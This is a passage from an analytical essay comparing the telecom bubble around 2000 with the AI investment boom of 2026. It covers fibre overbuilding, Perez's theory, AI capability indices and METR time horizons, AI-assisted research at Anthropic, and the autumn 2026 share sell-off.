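|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other data | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Internet use grows 16-fold in this projection, but total demand grows only fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre about fivefold. That would have been reasonable if each fibre had still carried only what it did in 1997. But engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, each with its own signal, which raised a fibre's capacity about 100-fold. Combined with the added fibre, this multiplied potential capacity by about 500.

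Even that looked inadequate to anyone who believed the "doubling every 100 days" claim. At that rate, Internet traffic would have grown 12.5-fold every year and needed about 2,500 times the entire 1997 network by the end of 2001, so a company that accepted the claim had good reason to keep building.

Some people thought that demand would follow supply anyway. In 1998 the telecom analyst Jack Grubman compared networks to an attic and wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." That year, Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. The network reported brisk use of the new capacity in a press release, but Coffman and Odlyzko found in its records that traffic had risen by less than a third.

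In September 2002 Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, citing the research firm TeleGeography. Such figures depend on what the analyst counts. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), TeleGeography estimated that about 10% of fibres carried any traffic, and that companies had switched on only 10% of the available channels on those fibres. This would mean that about 1% of the potential capacity was in use. An RHK analyst counted only the capacity that companies had fully equipped, and estimated that traffic filled 5% to 15% of it.

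These percentages make the waste look worse than it was. Most of the cost of a cable route is for digging and permission to dig, so it makes sense to lay plenty of cheap extra fibre at the same time. A company that laid a cable of 432 fibres and used only 10 might have made a sensible decision, even with 98% of them idle. Companies can add the expensive equipment at the ends of the cable as traffic grows.

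Duplication was a worse problem. A consultant in Washington told Gerena, who was writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that each company was laying fibre next to what another had put down the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on new trenches.

A cautious company can be ruined when more optimistic competitors sell the same thing, as happened to Global Crossing, which went bankrupt. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, recalls learning through later lawsuits that its business plan assumed demand would roughly double each year, which it did. The company had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but they didn't, and competitors who expected much faster growth built alongside it. Its expansion into networks on land hurt it too.

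The effect on income was severe. Dreazen reported that bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. A company that sold only at the going rate and doubled its traffic in both years would have carried four times as much at about 12% of the old price. Its revenue would have roughly halved, while its debt payments stayed the same. Companies that shed their debts in bankruptcy could then undercut those that hadn't.

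Traffic was never a good guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that at the end of 2000, American mobile phones generated a small fraction of the traffic on the internet's backbones, but mobile companies earned more than twice as much revenue as companies selling internet connections.

Researchers disagree about how foolish all this was. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), Odlyzko calls gullibility the principal cause of bubbles. Couper and colleagues put more weight on how uncertain the market had become after so much changed at once. Uncertainty explains why forecasts were wrong but not why so few people checked a figure that implied several megabits a second through a dial-up modem, so Odlyzko has the better case on that point.

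### What kept growing after 2000

The internet kept growing through the worst of the crash. Odlyzko estimates that monthly US backbone traffic quadrupled in two years, from between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 to between 80,000 and 140,000 in December 2002. The number of people online worldwide grew from roughly 400 million in 2000 to more than 600 million in 2002, and US online retail sales rose from about $28 billion to about $45 billion over the same period.

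Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001, while its annual sales nearly doubled, from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. Amazon is also the best counterexample to the view that the crash proved buying internet shares was stupid. Someone who bought at the 1999 high and held on for ten years got their money back, and later made a fortune. But an investor in 1999 would have had to pick Amazon from hundreds of companies and then hold the shares while losing nearly everything they had invested.

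After the crash, some well-informed people became too pessimistic about the growth of internet traffic. Vint Cerf, an early architect of the internet who was then an executive at WorldCom, estimated in 2002 that growth might slow to 40% in 2003. Odlyzko later put it at more than 70%.

### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez offers a general explanation for such episodes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. They began with mechanised factories and canals, followed by steam and railways, then steel and electricity, then oil, cars and mass production, and finally information technology, which she dates from the first microprocessor in 1971. Each lasts about half a century and goes through the same sequence:

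1. **Installation.** Investors back the new technology, and early successes attract more money than good projects can absorb. They pay for infrastructure well ahead of demand, and share prices lose touch with profits.
2. **Crash and turning point.** Prices collapse and a recession usually follows. Governments change the rules that allowed the excesses.
3. **Deployment.** Companies that make and sell things take the lead from financiers. They use the infrastructure already in place, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

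In this theory, a crash is not evidence against the technology. It comes about halfway through, and the greater benefits come afterward. *A Pause, Then Big Growth for Telecom*, a Los Angeles Times column from February 2002, similarly called the telecom collapse a perfectly normal shakeout.

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is one of Perez's cases, and it had its own version of the traffic myth. Odlyzko retells a story about a man who estimated traffic for a proposed railway. He counted the sheep at a town on its fair day, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the total to allow for development. He concluded that the sheep alone would earn the railway 15%. Shareholders lost heavily in the crash that followed, but Britain kept many of the lines.

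Perez's theory describes these episodes well but is weak as a forecasting tool. It rests on five cases, and she dated their phases knowing how each had turned out. The phases also overlap more than the scheme suggests. By the 1929 crash, which belongs to her fourth revolution, Americans already owned about 23 million cars in a country with about 30 million households, so the car looks to have been well into its deployment. American mobile phone subscriptions grew from 200,000 in 1985 to 97 million in 2000 without a crash first.

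According to Perez's scheme, the years after 2000 should have been unusually prosperous. Instead, they brought the financial crisis of 2008 and years of slow productivity growth. Perez replied that the dot-com and 2008 crashes belonged to one long turning point, and that prosperity depends on governments steering investment towards production. She could be right, but if a turning point can last a decade or more, investors can learn very little from the theory about when anything will happen.

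AI's place in the scheme is also unclear. Perez has described AI as a development within the information revolution, not as a new revolution. On that view, the AI boom has arrived decades after the installation phase, and her sequence gives no particular reason to expect it to end in a crash. Anyone who uses her sequence to predict a crash has to disagree with her and treat AI as a sixth revolution.

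### Whether the surplus fibre was useful

Many people find consolation in the idea that the telecom bust cost investors their money but gave everyone else cheap infrastructure. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* makes this claim in its title. Bankruptcy makes the infrastructure cheap. For example, a transatlantic cable that 360networks built for $850 million later sold for $18 million and cost about $10 million a year to run. For a 10% annual return on what they paid, the builder would have needed to earn about $95 million a year from the cable, and the buyer only about $12 million.

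Low prices seem to have helped broadband spread. Odlyzko estimated in late 2002 that the long-distance capacity for one broadband household cost about $3 a month. If prices fell 65% in each of the two previous years, the same capacity would have cost about $25 a month in 2000, more than the $20 or so that an ordinary home subscription cost then. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the glut, because a hundredfold increase in what a fibre could carry would have made capacity much cheaper even without any bankruptcies.

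The fibre may have been less useful than people assume. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that quite a lot of it might never carry any traffic. Two decades later, Odlyzko had the impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 had stayed unused because better fibre came on the market, though he said he would love to see real data on this. Equipment for undersea cables also became outdated quickly. Operators shut down the first transatlantic fibre cable in 2002, only 14 years after it opened, because a single colour of light on the newest cables could carry about 18 times as much traffic as the entire old cable.

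Most of the surplus was also in cables between cities, while Laser Focus World put the bottleneck in the last stretch of the network, which connects individual homes and offices. Spare fibre between New York and Chicago did not help someone whose only connection was an old telephone line. Phone and cable companies still had to spend heavily on local connections after the crash.

Some of the most lasting value may have come from the digging. Companies commonly buried four pipes, called conduits, and pulled fibre through only one. Odlyzko has heard that in at least some cases later owners ran newer fibre through the empty ones. This let them skip the digging, which was the expensive part and which the original investors had already paid for.

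## Whether AI capability is rising as chess ratings did

A forecast for AI like the 1985 projection for chess needs a measure that rises steadily and a point on that measure that represents human ability. For about two years, AI has had a measure that rises fairly steadily. Nobody has found a good way to set the human point, because people's abilities vary so much from task to task.

### An index and a stopwatch

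The nearest thing AI has to a chess rating is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It treats tests as opponents. A model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores on that test climb as models improve. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. This is the Elo formula with an adjustable slope, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes fitting all three quantities at once to the scores of many models on many tests. The index can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. It needs those links because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to use up a test within one to three years.

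On Epoch's index, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126.2, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026, scores 167. Little of that rise came in the first year. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the top score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits the scores without using information about time or computing power, so the method does not assume a straight line. But the line covers only two years, compared with 34 for the Swedish chess ratings.

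METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least eight doublings in three years. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

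Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon agree fairly well. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's own recent trend.

Neither measure is as reliable as a chess rating. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes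 to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

The objection that progress looks different on different scales applies to both ECI and Elo. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, is right that one more point on an index need not mean the same gain in general ability. ECI points have a definite meaning only as predictions of test scores, and Elo points only as predictions of chess results. That is enough for chess, where people want to predict the results.

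The index also has no natural human level. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Most people find abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single score for human ability would therefore be badly wrong on one of those tests.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

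ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which players must work out the rules themselves. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. In a statement that OpenAI published, the foundation's Greg Kamradt called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change".

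OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 99.9%, achieved with supporting software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. MindStudio points out that OpenAI compared this score with those that older models had earned under less favourable conditions. The 62.7% score is the fairer comparison.

A steady gain in ability can produce a jump like this when a task counts as done only if every step is right. Suppose a game takes ten correct decisions. A model that gets each one right 60% of the time will finish 0.6% of games, and one that gets each right 95% of the time will finish 60%. The score rises about a hundredfold, although the decisions have only gone from fairly good to very good.

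Epoch's slopes show how long the steep part of the curve lasts on different tests. The table compares these tests with chess, assuming that chess programs gain 50 Elo a year and AI models gain 14 ECI points a year.

| Contest | Gain needed to go from 20% to 80% | Time at a steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chess against a fixed opponent | 482 Elo points | Nearly 10 years |
| WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks | About 35 ECI points | 2.5 years |
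| The original ARC-AGI | About 13 ECI points | 11 months |

AI overtakes people on a single test far faster than chess programs overtook a single player, even when AI's underlying progress is just as steady.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than that, however. Astra was about 12 index points above Opus 4.6. On a test with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, a 12-point gain would have raised a score of 0.5% to only about 6%. Reaching 62.7% requires a slope more than twice as steep. ARC-AGI-3 may have such a slope, since its games penalize small mistakes, and scores very close to zero are a poor measure of how far a model is below the test's level. Or the newest models may have improved specifically at this kind of task, perhaps because companies had seen what the test looked like. Astra's broader results were less startling. It gained 6 points over its predecessor on the Intelligence Index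 of Artificial Analysis (2026), which put it level with Claude Fable 5.1.

### One game and many jobs

Winning eight games out of ten is an excellent result for a chess player, but a worker who fails at two tasks out of ten may soon lose the job. METR therefore also publishes much shorter horizons for 80% success. The forum user tdko lists METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Even an 80% success rate is modest if tasks depend on one another. At that rate, if nobody catches the mistakes, ten tasks in a row would all succeed only 11% of the time.

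The two horizons had grown together, but according to a discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, the 50% horizon had recently grown faster. One participant suspected that measurement noise was the cause. If so, the recent trend at 50% somewhat exaggerates progress.

Tests also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning works best in coding and mathematics because answers there are easy to check. Chess is the extreme case, since the rules determine who has won. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR extended its test suite beyond such tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none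 of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evidence from real work is also mixed. *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on paid freelance projects with a professional's. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. The straight-line projection for chess implies that a machine would have taken about the same share of the points from the champion in 1990, six years before matching him. The 15.8% figure alone is compatible with both a sceptic's focus on the 84% failure rate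 and the view Jones would take, that AI is at the bottom of an S-curve.

The best evidence against the benchmark trend comes from inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at their own researchers' tasks. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark estimates of this time horizon were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

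Part of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. Its times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, which the benchmark trend would close in seven or eight months. The slow growth is harder to explain. Researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would keep its success rate low, just as an improving chess player meets stronger opponents and doesn't win every tournament. Chess ratings correct for opponents' strength. OpenAI's figures sort tasks only by length, so they could understate progress. They are still the closest anyone has come to measuring the work in dispute, and they give forecasters reason to be wary of equating hours on a benchmark with hours of real work.

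### How wide the human range is

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the gap in intelligence between an average person and Einstein looks enormous to us but is tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If AI improves steadily on this scale, it will spend a long time below human level and then pass everyone almost at once.

Chess is the standard example of slow progress through the range of human ability. Programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to Kasparov's. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found a similar pattern in other games, though backgammon took only about two decades. She saw no strong reason to expect that combining many narrow skills, each improving at its own rate, would make overall progress much faster.

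Grace also gave reasons why general AI might differ from chess. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she calculated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain might add 300 points. At that rate, a machine would cross the 2,000 points between beginner and champion in about seven doublings of computing, instead of 33 or more. Grace acknowledges that the calculation combines shaky correlations, and it is best taken as a reason not to rule out a faster rise.

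The blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's evidence, and then tried to explain how both could be right. He suggested that machines might be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that their average could stay in the human range for years. He thought this happened with self-driving cars, which have fast reflexes but cope badly with ice or animals on the road. Still, he found it surprising that the average would land in the human range so often. He also suggested that people are far above other animals, so even a small part of that distance contains a lot of human variation, which would slow AI's passage through the human range. But evolution covered the distance quickly, so intelligence might be easy to increase once a system has the right design.

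Language models' skills have developed unevenly. They outscored most people on factual exams years before they could reliably finish an afternoon's office work. A single date for AI overtaking humans therefore doesn't mean much, but an occupation can still change quickly if AI improves at the necessary skill it is worst at.

### AI that helps to build AI

Chess programs supplied games for testing and training later programs, but they didn't do their programmers' work. AI systems now do some of their developers' work. If that speeds up research, the straight-line trend in AI capability should start to curve upwards, and a forecast modelled on chess would underestimate progress.

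METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. Employees put their own gain at around twelvefold, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. Both numbers could be true, because if AI made a little over half of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast.

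METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

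As a rough check, Anthropic's best score in Epoch's table rose from 130 in June 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or 22 points a year, about 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and slightly ahead by June, so some of its gain came from catching up, as Naam argues. The top score among all companies accelerated much less. It rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, only slightly faster than the earlier trend.

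Anthropic's estimate was lower than METR's but also showed acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), says that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He grants that the released models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The case for continuing acceleration therefore relies on unreleased models, which few people outside Anthropic have seen. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic by some amount, but the public evidence doesn't yet show a bend in the overall trend.

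### What would happen if spending stopped growing

Chess programmers mostly relied on advances in computing that other people paid for. Businesses and households bought faster computers for their own reasons, and chess programs got stronger by running on them. Deep Blue, which used special chips, was an exception. Early neural-network researchers also benefited from graphics cards that video gamers had paid for, but today's AI companies pay for their own growth. According to Epoch, Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

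Computing power has grown much faster for AI than it did for chess. Chess programs' computing power grew 38% a year, so it took about seven years to grow tenfold. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. If chess computing had grown that fast and each tenfold increase had still added 242 Elo points, programs would have crossed the 2,000-point human range in about 13 years instead of roughly half a century.

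Better methods provide the rest of AI's gains. In "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in computing power itself, it gives about 13-fold annual growth in effective computing power. On a logarithmic scale, computing power contributes 59% of that growth and methods contribute 41%.

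These shares give a rough estimate of the effect of a halt if the index rises with the logarithm of effective computing, as chess ratings rose with the logarithm of ordinary computing. The middle row shows the case where companies keep spending the same amount and cheaper chips let them buy 38% more computing each year, the rate at which computing grew for chess programs.

| Computing for AI training | ECI points per year | Time for the horizon to double |
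|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.5-fold a year | 14 | 4.3 months |
| Grows 38% a year | 7.5 | 8 months |
| Stays the same | 5.7 | 10.5 months |

So progress would slow by about half if spending stopped growing, and by about 60% if computing stopped growing. Ho and colleagues' margin of error for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 4 to 7 points a year in the last row.

The true slowdown could well be larger. Researchers need computing to find better methods, because they test ideas by training models, and some methods help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argued in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025) that much of the past gain from methods came from those that help only at large scale. Companies have also been moving computing into reinforcement learning, which began with a small share of the total. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies it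 by 50, but a company can do this only once, and *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow when the share becomes sizeable, even if total spending keeps rising. But AI that does more of the research could partly replace the missing money.

By the table's estimates, if computing stopped growing entirely, AI scores on a test like the original ARC-AGI would take a little over two years to rise from 20% to 80%, instead of 11 months. That would still be much less time than chess programs took to overtake any one player.

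## Whether the AI investment boom matches the years around 2000

AI companies can keep adding computing power only as long as customers, lenders or shareholders pay for it. In the autumn of 2026 shareholders became much less willing to pay. AI shares reached record prices in early October, then fell so far that by late November financial columnists were asking whether the dot-com bust was happening again.

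The table compares the two booms on the features people cite most often. The investment figures for 2000 are approximate, and some rows compare slightly different measures because nobody collected the same figure in both periods.

| Feature | Around 2000 | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss of leading new companies, as a share of revenue | Amazon, 31% (2000) | OpenAI, 109%; Anthropic, 3% (third quarter of 2026) |
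| Price-to-earnings ratio of technology shares, with the dot-com peak as 100 | 100 | 56 (October 2025) |
| Capital expenditure, as a share of US GDP | About 1.2% (telecom companies, 2000) | About 2.6% (five technology companies, 2026) |
| Capital expenditure per dollar of revenue | About $0.40 | About $5.50 |
| Debts and commitments | WorldCom owed $41 billion, Global Crossing $12 billion | OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing, Anthropic at least $518 billion |
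| Vendor financing | Lucent, $7.2 billion committed to customers | Nvidia, up to $100 billion for OpenAI alone |
| Use of capacity | 2.7% of US fibre in use (2002) | Over 90% of new data-centre capacity reserved before construction |
| Useful life | 14 years for the first transatlantic fibre cable | 5 to 6 years assumed for servers |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 27% (2000 peak) | 41% (end of 2025) |

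The GDP row compares roughly $120 billion of US telecom investment in 2000 with the $828 billion that five technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Thanh Niên's *Cổ phiếu AI lao dốc, liệu 'bong bóng dot-com' có quay lại?* (2026). Some of that money will go to data centres outside the United States, so the figure of 2.6% of GDP is a little high. AI investment is still about twice as large relative to the economy as telecom investment was in 2000.

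The revenue row needs more caution. Most telecom revenue in 2000 came from telephone calls, which had little to do with the internet. The AI figure is the $828 billion divided by the $150 billion a year that Azhar estimated customers were spending on AI in May 2026. This ratio makes the AI companies look more financially stretched than they are, because most of the big spenders can also draw on profits from advertising, software or online shopping.

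The price-to-earnings figure, from the consultancy Oxford Economics, dates from a year before the sell-off. It seems to conflict with the Shiller ratio, which was close to its dot-com peak two months later. But the Shiller ratio covers the whole market and averages earnings over ten years, so it looks high whenever profits have recently soared. If a company earned an average of $1 a share over the past decade but $3 in the past year, and its shares cost $60, its Shiller ratio is 60 and its ordinary ratio is 20. The ordinary ratio is the better guide if earnings stay at $3, but relying on it is dangerous if they fall.

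When a few companies make up more of an index, a fall in their shares lowers the index more. If the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 lost half their value and the other shares didn't move, the index would fall by about 20% now, compared with about 14% in 2000. Anyone with a pension in an index fund therefore has a larger stake in this boom than in the last one.

### The case that it is happening again

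Onwurah, who lost her job and her right to live in the United States when her telecom employer failed, draws on that experience to argue that the two booms are alike. She now chairs the science committee of Britain's House of Commons and wants the government to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to plan for an AI crash, so she has a policy to promote. She mainly argues that AI companies, like the telecom companies, depend on borrowed money and on financing from their suppliers, both of which can disappear at once.

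Onwurah cites an estimate that AI infrastructure will need more than $2.5 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 to justify its cost. Revenue would have to double every year for four years from Azhar's $150 billion to come close. Leading AI companies have recently grown faster than that, but few industries of this size have kept growing so fast. Onwurah adds that customers would mostly have to find the money by cutting salaries, so success could be almost as disruptive as failure. She doesn't consider that customers could also pay out of higher sales.

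The best-known example of circular finance involves Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI is to pay Oracle, a software company, $300 billion over five years for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. Thanh Niên reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that such arrangements in AI have passed $1 trillion. That total probably depends heavily on how many of the announced deals companies carry out.

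Lucent mostly lent money to its customers, whereas Nvidia often buys shares in them. A shareholder can't force a struggling company into bankruptcy by demanding repayment, so buying shares is safer for the customer than lending, though no safer for the supplier. Nvidia also lends, according to *The AI boom had a really bad week*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR published by NHPR. NPR discloses that Anthropic gives it money.

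OpenAI's spending commitments are the most worrying part of this picture. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, puts them at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, or almost four times OpenAI's current revenue. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it expected to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the money would last about three years, but the commitments imply much faster spending.

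Anthropic is in a much stronger position. Reuters' *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. That averages $52 billion a year, less than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

A promise to buy computing is less rigid than a bond, because the buyer and supplier can renegotiate it. But the supplier may have borrowed to build the capacity that the buyer promised to use. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's backlog of computing orders. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle might well be the first company in trouble with its lenders.

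A financial adviser writing in Kiplinger's *Are We in an AI Earnings Bubble?* answers the common objection that AI companies, unlike the dot-coms, make profits. (Advisers have something to gain from worried readers, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.) It runs:

1. The large cloud companies are spending more cash than they bring in.
2. Much of that spending becomes profit at the chip makers, whose share prices therefore look reasonable against their earnings.
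3. If the cloud companies don't earn enough from AI, they will cut their spending.
4. The chip makers' earnings will then fall, and their share prices will fall with them.

On this view, a moderate price-to-earnings ratio gives little protection, because the earnings are part of the boom. The evidence for the first step is good. Thanh Niên reports that four of the five biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning the cash from their businesses did not cover their investment. The third step is a forecast, and companies with large profits from other businesses can delay the predicted outcome for a long time.

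The same adviser raises an accounting question. Critics accuse the cloud companies of assuming that servers last five or six years, when they used to assume three or four. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers. If it spreads the cost over three years, it subtracts $20 billion a year from its profits. If it spreads the cost over six, it subtracts only $10 billion, so its profits are $10 billion a year higher for the first three years, though it has spent the same money. This is proper if the servers stay useful for six years, but chips are improving so quickly that nobody can be sure they will.

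### The case that it is different

Early in 2026 the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures argued the opposite, as described in City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble*. Redpoint, which gains when others value young technology companies highly, argues that telecom companies could lay extra fibre cheaply and did so long before anyone needed it. Data centres are expensive and need a great deal of electricity, so developers usually find customers first. Customers had reserved more than 90% of new capacity before construction started.

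Revenue figures since then support Redpoint's claim that demand is real. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic published its results to sell shares and would face lawsuits if they were false.

Redpoint's comparison of capacity is weaker than it looks because it compares the fibre that customers were using with the data centre capacity that customers have promised to pay for. OpenAI is one of the largest of those data centre customers, so part of the 90% depends on OpenAI's finances. A fair comparison would need the share of finished data centres that are busy with paid work, which companies don't publish.

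Hank Smith, who heads investment strategy at the wealth manager Haverford Trust, told NPR that the prospects for AI were "not based on a pie in the sky". He said that Meta and Apple are unlikely to go out of business the way many dot-coms did. He is right about this, though he manages clients' money and presumably wants them to stay calm. He also expected AI shares to be out of favour through 2027, and left open whether investors would get the returns they hoped for.

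The profits of the leading companies only partly distinguish the AI boom from the dot-com boom, because Cisco was also profitable. It earned about $2.7 billion in its 2000 financial year, and at its peak investors were paying around $200 for each dollar of that profit. Its shares collapsed because they were severely overpriced and because orders then fell, and only the overpricing is clearly milder now.

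If AI companies have built too much, their surplus chips will be nearly worthless within several years, and later users won't inherit anything like the empty conduits that telecom companies left in the ground. Buildings and grid connections will last longer, but they cost much less than the chips. The chips' short life also means that a glut would clear sooner. Companies that stopped buying in 2027 would need replacements by the early 2030s, whereas unused fibre could hold prices down for a decade.

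On these arguments, the two booms differ most in demand and are most alike in finance. AI companies have many paying customers, whereas the telecom companies had too little traffic to fill their cables. But companies in a growing industry can still promise more than they will earn.

### The autumn sell-off

Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6, 2026, when the company was worth nearly $6 trillion. By November 20 they had fallen 47.5% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*), while the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. The worst day was November 20, when Nvidia fell 14% and the Nasdaq 5.3%.

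Nvidia's business was still growing. That same week it reported strong earnings and raised its revenue outlook for 2027. So investors were reacting to the prospect of a fall in profits, and they may have been wrong. But good results can come shortly before a decline, as they did at Cisco. In the quarter that ended in October 2000, Cisco's sales were 66% higher than a year earlier, even though its shares had been falling for months. Its sales started to shrink in early 2001.

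People at the time blamed the fall on several things that had little to do with whether AI was profitable, including interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates in September for the first time in more than three years, and investors expected another rise in December. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) puts inflation at 3.8%, nearly twice the central bank's target. Higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive and reduce what distant profits are worth today. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 due in ten years is worth $61 now, and at 6% it is worth $56. Interest rates had also been rising in 2000.

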